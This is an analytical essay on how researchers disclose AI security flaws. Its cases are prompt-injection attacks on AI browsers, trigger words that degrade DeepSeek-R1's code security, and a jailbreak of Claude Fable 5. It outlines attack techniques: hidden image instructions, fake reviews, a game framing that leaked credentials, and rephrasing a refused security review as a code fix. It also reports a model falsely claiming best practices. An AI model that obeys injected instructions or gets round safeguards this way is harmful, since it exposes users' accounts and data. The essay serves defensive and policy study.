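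Brave was right to say publicly that the fix had failed. Its own post had described the flaw as apparently patched, so users would have been falsely reassured if it had stayed silent. The update gave users a reason to keep Comet away from sensitive accounts, and it contained no new technique. Attackers learned only that some variation of the attack still worked, which they could have guessed. Brave should have updated the post again to say whether Perplexity ever solved the problem.

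### Brave's later reports

Brave went on to report similar flaws in other products, and handled some more carefully than others:

| Product | Reported | Fix that Brave verified | Brave's publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellou, an AI browser | 20 August 2025 | None recorded | 21 October 2025 |
| Comet, a new flaw | 1 October 2025 | None recorded | 21 October 2025 |
| Opera Neon, an AI browser | 14 October 2025 | 21 October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
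| Mozilla Tabstack, a browsing service for AI agents | 13 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Cotypist, a writing assistant | 1 June 2026 | None recorded | June 2026 |

The new Comet flaw involved instructions written in an image too faintly for a person to notice. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib record in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Brave gave Perplexity notice of publication the day after reporting the flaw. They don't record any reply from Perplexity, and Willison couldn't tell from the post whether Perplexity or Fellou had fixed its flaw. A flaw in Comet mattered more than it would have in August, because Perplexity had made the browser free to everyone on 2 October. Before then, only subscribers paying $200 a month and selected people from a waiting list could use it.

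Brave left the Opera Neon flaw out of the same post at Opera's request. Opera says its bug bounty system had rejected the report by mistake, and that its staff found it on 20 October, the day before Brave planned to publish. They asked for a delay and deployed a fix within hours. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib confirm in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* that Brave waited until it had checked the fix.

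Opera rated the flaw low-risk, partly because of the 10% success rate. That rate is still high for an attack on a web page, since it would succeed against about 100 of every 1,000 people who asked for a summary. But Neon was in early access, so few people were exposed, and Brave lost very little by waiting.

In June 2026, Brave also showed Mozilla and Cotypist the relevant parts of its draft. Both confirmed that those parts were accurate, according to Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*. More finders should take this precaution, since it takes little effort. Cotypist had confirmed the problem but not yet a fix. Its flaw was less dangerous than the others because the program only suggests words, and the user has to accept them.

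### Telling a safety report from marketing

Brave's posts were also good publicity. They praise Brave's privacy protections and mention its roughly 100 million users. Kaul Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, lists ten articles and posts about the research and writes that the research "shaped the conversation in 2025". This publicity gives readers a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting Brave, though it doesn't make the findings false.

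A dated timeline helps because the other company can contradict it. Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents* gives the same dates as Brave for the Tabstack report, and Opera's account largely matches Brave's. Readers can also use a timeline to correct mistakes in the press. PPC Land says Brave first reported the Comet flaw on 20 August, and Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet that risked sensitive user data* gives 11 August. Either date would make Brave look much more aggressive than it was.

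Evidence that others can reproduce is more important still. Brave published a demonstration and explained the cause, but gave no success rate or version number. This mattered little because Perplexity accepted the finding. But Perplexity disputed a claim by the security company SquareX that a hidden feature of Comet could let attackers run commands on users' computers. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* reports that Perplexity called the claim "entirely false". Perplexity said the attack required a user to install malware by hand, and that SquareX had sent only a link to a document Perplexity couldn't open. SquareX replied that three outside researchers had reproduced the attack and that Perplexity had since quietly blocked it. Readers can't tell who is right from the two companies' statements. Dated messages and the exact versions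 tested would have helped.

The finder should also run the same test on its own product. Brave discovered the Comet flaw while comparing other companies' browsers with its plans for Leo, but its report included no results for Leo. There was little to test in August 2025, because Leo couldn't yet browse for its users. Brave released that feature to early testers in December, in a separate profile without access to the user's usual logged-in accounts. It offered double rewards for reports of security flaws and admitted that its safeguards "do not eliminate risks such as prompt injection".

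Early in 2026, outside researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers, including Comet and Brave, for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Comet's assistant, unlike Brave's Leo, could read material that one website had embedded from another, which could let a malicious page steal that material. But they tested stable releases, which probably didn't yet include Brave's new browsing feature.

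Brave's assistant did much worse than Comet in a November test by Zendel, Levy and colleagues (*Voluntary Servitude*, 2026). They put fake reviews on a live page and asked four browser assistants to recommend a business, 20 times for each type of attack. When the reviews contained direct instructions, Comet never chose the attacker's business and Brave's assistant always did. When the reviews contained only made-up claims of safety problems at other businesses, Comet chose the attacker's business in 60% of trials and Brave's assistant chose it every time. A bad recommendation is far less serious than a stolen login code, and 20 trials is a small number. Still, a company that publicises this weakness in a rival's browser ought to publish comparable results for its own.

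Naming the affected product is usually better than leaving it out, provided the finder gives its maker a chance to respond. Leaving out the name could avoid the suspicion that the report is marketing. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) named no products after the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The firm also thought the problem was common to AI browsers. But users couldn't tell whether their browser was among those tested, and the vendors that refused to cooperate avoided embarrassment.

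### Prompt injection in late 2026

Some AI browsers now resist simple attacks fairly well. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension on 123 attack cases in 2025, new safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, according to PPC Land. In Zendel and colleagues' test, direct instructions never worked on Comet or OpenAI's Codex browser, and worked in 20% of trials on Microsoft's Edge. But the invented safety problems fooled Edge every time and Codex in 20% of trials. Nobody seems to have repeated the same attacks on the same browsers since 2025, so there is no reliable figure for overall improvement.

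More serious attacks still work too. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX got AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to leak login details. LayerX did this by presenting the task to the assistant as a game. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most of the vendors hadn't fixed the problem by the end of June.

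Successful attacks in tests don't show how often users encounter them. Zendel and colleagues cite a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. The risk on an ordinary page is therefore low, but an attacker can send a chosen victim to a malicious page.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". Mozilla's fix for Tabstack instead limits what an agent can do once an injection succeeds. It stops the agent from filling in sensitive fields without approval and, by default, from sending form data to a different website. These limits are ordinary code, so a rival can retest them more conclusively than a model's judgement, by assuming that the hidden instruction succeeds and checking whether the data still gets out.

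## Trigger words in DeepSeek-R1, and how to warn those who run a model

Brave could report Comet's flaw to a company able to update the browser for everyone. Nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. In November 2025, the US security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The businesses already running copies of the model most needed to know, but nobody had a list of them.

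### What CrowdStrike found

For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and gave R1 each one with 121 versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes. One version told R1 that it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which had no bearing on the task. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. They used a downloaded copy of the full R1, so any filters in DeepSeek's own app couldn't affect the results.

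With no added words, R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure.

Tibet may not account for all of that. The Washington Post had reported some of the results in September, and according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, 22.8% of R1's answers had flaws when the request mentioned an industrial control system but no sensitive place or group. R1 gave 250 answers to each version of the system prompt, so if both figures come from the same run, they represent 68 flawed answers with Tibet and 57 without, a gap that chance could easily produce. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious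 movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give the average rate for each. The clearest jump was to 42.1%, for control systems run by the Islamic State.

An automated judge graded the code, and its verdicts matched a human's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between the prompts rather than create one. But CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could see the trigger words, which might have influenced its verdicts too.

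Some of the failures were serious. When asked for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 produced invalid code with secret values written directly into it, along with a claim that it followed "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, R1 built a web app about Uyghurs that let anyone open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated that request several times and found severe flaws in every result, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

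### Whether it was a backdoor

R1's behaviour resembles a backdoor because it depends on particular words and an ordinary test would miss it. A deployer checking R1 on a standard set of coding problems would probably never mention Tibet. But somebody who plants a backdoor usually wants it to work reliably, and these words only made insecure code more common, as R1 also wrote plenty of it without them.

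CrowdStrike said it didn't have enough information to identify the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation is that training R1 to comply with Chinese law, which requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, with bad code as a side effect. When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The September report included two other possibilities, sabotage on government orders and training data in which code from places like Tibet was worse.

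The Islamic State result fits CrowdStrike's explanation better than it fits sabotage, since almost everyone condemns that group and a model could pick up the association from any country's text. It isn't decisive, because Beijing opposes the group too. CrowdStrike didn't test a remote place unconnected with China's political disputes, such as Lapland. If "based in Lapland" had made the code just as bad, political training would be a less likely cause. DeepSeek's training records might settle the question, but outsiders don't have them.

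R1's refusals are stronger evidence of deliberate design. It refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. The researchers ran the model without external filters, so the refusals must have come from its parameters. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", which sounds more sinister than it is, because a user can see a refusal and get the code elsewhere but may never notice a security hole.

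Some readers of the study claimed much more than it did. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* includes the lines "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it." FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, connected the findings to "cyber espionage", although insecure code is not evidence of spying. CrowdStrike put its doubts about intent near the end of the study. A finder can't control what others write, but it can put such doubts beside the headline figure.

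CrowdStrike doesn't mention telling DeepSeek before publication, and there seems to be no public record that it did, or that DeepSeek replied. For two months, deployers had alarming percentages from a newspaper but not the full list of trigger words or the method. CrowdStrike should have given DeepSeek a week or two to check the first figures and comment, then published them with the method.

### Evaluations by the US government

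CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US Commerce Department, published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It tested for broader weaknesses than CrowdStrike did. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. This matters to a business choosing a model to read its email. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

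The US government was not a neutral source. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A presidential plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI compared DeepSeek with the products of American companies, which stood to gain customers, so its report raises much the same suspicions as one from a rival lab. The announcement doesn't mention giving DeepSeek notice or a chance to respond.

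Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford develops open models with few restrictions, so he too has a stake in the argument. He objected that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware, which is true, but its announcement hadn't claimed any. He also said CAISI should have tested other open models, such as Llama and Mistral. That would have been useful, though CAISI did include gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. His best objection was to CAISI's private tests, which nobody outside can rerun. An evaluator can have good reason to keep tests from the developer, but one with such an obvious interest needs an outsider to check its work.

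DeepSeek seems not to have answered CAISI publicly either. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry told the United States in July 2026 to stop smearing Chinese AI companies. The ministry's statement was about a different accusation, that the companies had trained their models on American models' answers.

CAISI's later work was more careful. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI concluded that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, though easier than the closed US models it tested. A government with an interest in the outcome is more believable when it reports results that favour the other side. CAISI also printed Z.ai's claims about the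 model beside its own results, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

The comparison still wasn't equal. CAISI tested the American models as their developers serve them, including any extra filters, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers. That is the right test for a business that plans to run the files itself, but CAISI acknowledged that the results are less informative about Z.ai's own service. CAISI worked with UK AISI to test an even newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. The two institutes found that its safeguards didn't block the development of software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A second government's involvement makes such a finding harder to dismiss as American industrial policy.

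CAISI (2026) published the GLM-5.2 results 31 days after the model came out. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). A warning that early would reach businesses before they had built anything on the model. But three days leaves little time to find mistakes or hear from the developer, so the first assessment should be short and clearly provisional.

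Even a slow public warning is better for deployers than a secret one, which intelligence agencies can use but a hospital running the model will never see. In June 2026, US senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. He argued that the published evaluations helped businesses avoid unsafe models. An executive order that month had also set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after the letter, so any ban was incomplete.

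### Why an embargo works badly for open weights

The developer of an open-weight model can only upload a corrected version and hope that people install it. Many won't hear about it, and those who have fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat that work. DeepSeek released R1-0528 as a successor to R1, but this did not change the copies of R1 already on other people's machines.

Companies also rename their copies of a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee reported that much of American companies' use of Chinese AI is hard to track. Companies can adapt and rename a model, then build it into products that don't disclose its origin, and replacing it can take months. The report is openly hostile to Chinese AI, but the same is true of American open-weight models.

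A flaw can even spread to a model built on another company's model. DeepSeek made several smaller versions of R1 by training existing models on R1's answers. CrowdStrike tested one based on Meta's Llama and found that the trigger words often affected it even more than they affected R1. A deployer who thinks of it as a Llama model could easily ignore a warning about DeepSeek.

When a model's weights are open, deployers have to protect themselves, and an embargo hides the flaw from them as well as from attackers. Secrecy would have been especially pointless for R1's trigger words, because a Tibetan charity can get insecure code from R1 even when no attacker is involved, and an attacker would have trouble getting the word "Tibet" into somebody else's system prompt.

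A planted backdoor with a secret trigger is a much harder case, because the phrase that would let a deployer block the attack would also let an attacker carry it out. The finder should first give the phrase privately to the large companies that host the model, which can filter it or withdraw the model within days. It should then tell the public which files are affected, without printing the phrase.

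The finder could also distribute a hash of the trigger phrase, so that a deployer's software could hash incoming text and look for a match without the deployer knowing the phrase. This works only if the phrase is long and unpredictable and attackers have to use it exactly. Anyone could discover a short trigger by hashing guesses. Adding a random number before hashing prevents this in a commitment, but it wouldn't here, because the filtering software would need the number and anyone with the software could use it to test guesses.

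### How to reach the people running the model

No single notice will reach every deployer, so a finder has to use several routes, starting with the companies that can act for the most people:

1. Identify the affected files. The finder records their exact version and hash, and lists known descendants, including compressed copies and smaller models trained on the original's answers.
2. Tell the cloud companies and other services that host the model. They know who their customers are, and can add a filter or withdraw the model for all of them.
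3. Ask the site that distributes the files, such as Hugging Face, to put a notice on the download page. The model's own description there, its model card, is normally under the uploader's control, so a developer who disputes the finding may leave the warning out. People who downloaded the files last year may never look at the page again.
4. Publish a security advisory and request a CVE entry, a numbered record in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many companies automatically compare these records with the software they have installed. A renamed model won't match, however, and a tendency to write bad code may not qualify for an entry. CERT/CC can issue advisories as well.
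5. Send the advisory to organisations that deployers already follow. When US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models in September 2026, a security body for water utilities passed the advisory on within two days, as WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) shows. Public incident databases are a useful record too, such as the one containing the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), but a deployer has to think of searching them.
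6. Give the makers of scanning tools a way to recognise the flaw, for the benefit of deployers who missed everything else.

The simplest scanners check a model's files for malicious programs or compare the files' hashes with a list of known bad files. R1 would pass the first check because its flaw is in the parameters, and the second would miss any version of R1 that had been trained further, because training changes the hash.

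Scanners for hidden triggers instead run the model, looking for phrases that change its output sharply across many unrelated requests. They are best at finding a phrase that turns a behaviour fully on. An effect like the one in R1 is much harder to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many answers with the phrase and the same number without it:

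*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 19% and 27.2%, *n* is about 410, so checking a thousand phrases would take more than 400,000 answers, and about 50 harmless phrases would look suspicious by chance. The scanner would also have to measure the security of the code. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden triggers, and a deployer is far better off knowing which phrases to test than having to search for them.

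### What to say when there is no fix

CrowdStrike published nearly the whole list of trigger words, leaving out only the names of certain companies and organisations. This was the most useful thing it gave deployers, who could check a system prompt against the list in a few minutes. Its main advice, to test a model thoroughly in the setting where it will be used, was sound but vague. It didn't publish the 50 coding tasks, which deployers could have used to test a renamed or retrained copy of the model. CrowdStrike had no good reason to hold the tasks back, since the trigger words were of little use to attackers.

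A warning should give the failure rate both with and without the trigger, because the comparison can change what a deployer should do. At the rates CrowdStrike found, 1,000 pieces of code from R1 would include about 190 vulnerable ones without trigger words, and 272 if every request mentioned a control system in Tibet. A company that reviewed only the code for Tibetan customers would miss most of the vulnerable code. Deployers should check all of the model's code with a separate security tool or a human reviewer, and leave customers' locations and affiliations out of the system prompt unless the task needs them. A company that can't do this should use a different model.

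The finder should also say what it doesn't know. CrowdStrike acknowledged that the cause was uncertain, but its detailed results covered only R1 and one smaller version, so a deployer using a later DeepSeek model couldn't tell whether the warning applied. A good warning lists the versions tested and those nobody has tested yet. It includes the developer's reply, or the date the finder asked for one, and links to a page where corrections will appear. Deployers will need that page to learn whether the developer has released a fixed version and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

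### When to warn a closed model's deployers directly

The developer of a closed model knows who its customers are and can usually fix the model for all of them. But customers depend on the developer to tell them about the flaw, and the developer may prefer to fix it quietly. They need to know even if the fix works, because they may have to search their records for past attacks or warn their own users. If the fix fails, customers who know about the flaw can at least restrict what the model can access. Some also use a copy that the fix hasn't reached, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo on Microsoft's Azure.

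A lab that finds a flaw in a rival's closed model should normally leave these warnings to the rival, but ask in its first report when the rival will send them. If the rival refuses or doesn't answer, the lab should contact deployers itself, as long as they can do something useful in response. If attacks are already happening, the lab shouldn't wait for a reply. When there are too many deployers to contact, or the lab doesn't know who they are, it should publish a short notice with protective advice and no working attack.

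Leaks are the most obvious risk of telling deployers privately. If each of 100 companies has an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Most of these companies need to know only which product is affected, what an attacker could do, and which features to turn off. Their copy of the report can leave out the jailbreak or hidden instruction itself, which would limit the damage from a leak.

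A false alarm could cost deployers money if they shut down products over a flaw that their own settings already prevent. Even a genuine report can disrupt customers, and some cloud customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in it. Unless attacks are under way, the finder should give the developer a few days to reproduce the flaw before writing to anyone else, and should tell deployers whether the developer has confirmed it.

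The developer may also suspect that the lab is trying to win its customers, and it could be right. The lab's security staff should write the warning without the sales department's involvement. They should send the same text to every deployer and to the developer, and it should not mention the lab's own products. An independent body would be a better messenger if one were willing to act quickly. The conflict of interest is sharpest for a company like Microsoft, which sells its own AI products and also hosts other companies' models. It can warn its cloud customers within hours, and should make sure people who use the same model through a competing cloud hear about the flaw just as soon.

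## Amazon finds a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, and the government hears of it

Amazon, like Microsoft, makes AI models and sells other companies' models through its cloud. In June 2026 its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US government. The next day the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for almost three weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

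Amazon had mixed interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, and it sold Claude through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. When Fable 5 launched, Amazon promised customers that it came with "strong safeguards". Amazon also used Bedrock to sell its own Nova models, which its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes. An embarrassing flaw in Fable 5 might win customers for Nova, but it would also hurt Amazon's investment and a product Amazon had just recommended. Amazon therefore had less to gain than most rivals from exaggerating the flaw, and more to fear if criminals used it.

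### From launch to recall

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations, including Amazon, use Mythos models to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public, with filters that block many requests about cybersecurity. A jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore raised the fear that anyone could get the abilities Anthropic was reserving for trusted partners.

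Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak by Thursday 11 June, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. That day, Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call already scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because hackers might use such a model to attack the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

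On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw both models. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the US, could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang Lutnick that night, and Lutnick told him that the shutdown was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

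Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes how developers found automated work stopped halfway through and companies hurried to switch to other models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, including Nicholas Carlini, formerly of Google. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards inadequate, so the company made more. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

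### How Amazon raised the alarm

The people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan made the warning sound almost accidental. They also said Jassy had stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on a threat to national security. Both accounts can be true if Jassy brought the matter up in passing and Amazon then followed with the report. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fable 5 Crisis Continues* (2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jassy may have meant his calls only as a general warning.

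Amazon hasn't cleared this up. Its statement said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it doesn't share details of such discussions. This gives the impression that the government approached Amazon, but in both accounts Amazon raised the subject. Amazon also didn't confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

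Other companies contacted the government too. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a source who said Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns that week. Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes the stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

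Neither Axios nor Fox Business names the five companies or describes their evidence. If each had jailbroken Fable 5 independently, that would have been strong confirmation, but if they had only heard about Amazon's result and called to say they were worried too, the government still had only one finding. Their names also matter because some of them may compete with Anthropic without sharing Amazon's reasons for restraint.

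### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes to take them down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". According to another Axios version of the story, Anthropic immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it. The company source also said the government had taken part in pre-launch testing and explicitly approved the release.

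Officials said Anthropic had told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. Anthropic denied this, and a journalist who spent that day at its headquarters also said it was untrue. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of Politico's reporting, Amodei eventually spoke to officials in three calls. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but wouldn't commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

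Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said Amodei had refused and the government had then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides seem to mean different things by refusing. Nobody could have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes, so the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off. Amodei didn't agree to that, which officials took as a refusal, but Anthropic could still truthfully say it was willing to fix the flaw.

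Anthropic also knew more than "no details" suggests, because Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak. But it didn't know whether the government meant the same one. That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic discussed a report that "we believe is the basis of the government's directive".

The administration had a serious case. Anthropic had said repeatedly that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and then released one to the public behind filters. If Amazon's technique got through those filters, officials could reasonably expect an urgent response. One official accused the company of "recklessness", and another source told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Several sources told Fox Business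 that officials had made clear the launch would be the first test of the executive order on AI security signed on 2 June.

Anthropic replied that no company can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that it had said so at launch. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, every developer would have to stop releasing new models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed these powers for models that people use over the internet.

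The government also had older grievances. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that this suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic said officials never mentioned China in their discussions. The company was also in a public feud with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied that the feud had influenced the order, but Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives.

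Amazon's report may therefore have given officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted. The NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Jassy may not have expected an order on this scale, but he must have known about the feud.

### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's report isn't public. The best outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but helped when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which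 took several manual steps. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real software.

Accounts differ on how close this came to an attack. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the researchers had not shown Fable 5 producing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). Anthropic's first statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June the company acknowledged that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This admission is probably accurate, since it didn't help Anthropic's case, but a demonstration can fall well short of code that could be used in an attack.

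Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. It says Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

Those tests show that Amazon's examples weren't dangerous in themselves, but they don't show how much more the technique could have unlocked. If the researchers planted ten vulnerabilities easy enough for Haiku to find, a jailbroken Fable 5 would find all ten whether it was working at Haiku's level or at the full strength of Mythos. A better test would use vulnerabilities that Mythos can find and weaker models can't, and check how many of them Fable 5 finds with the jailbreak. A US official told Axios that the government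 ran its own tests, and officials told Amodei that the NSA's review of Amazon's findings was "proof". The government hasn't published its tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they were hard enough.

Security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. About 40 of them, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that defenders needed Fable 5 and that other models could do what it had done. Moussouris, who also signed, wrote that people defending software have to find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. She told the Washington Examiner that the order was a "misread of the research paper".

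The experts were right that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they didn't already have, but the examples could still be harmful, because the models attackers already had were dangerous too. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration, a danger that withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing to reduce.

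### The new filter and its cost

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first round of fixes, unless CAISI thought those fixes were strong by the industry's standards but not strong enough for Mythos.

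The filter made less difference than one might expect from the 99% figure. As Tom's Hardware points out, it recognises the reported kind of request but doesn't change the model's underlying abilities. Anthropic itself says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so a user whose request goes to Opus may get much the same answer as Amazon got from Fable 5. If Anthropic is right about the finding, that answer is harmless and the filter wasn't needed. If the administration was right, the filter is useful only if it also stops other ways of reaching the same abilities.

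Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would more often stop harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figures. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a low error rate affects many people. If 100 out of a million coding requests used Amazon's technique, a filter that caught 99 of them and wrongly stopped 1% of the rest would interrupt about 10,000 harmless requests. Moussouris had warned in June that nobody could block the technique without making models worse at finding bugs, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

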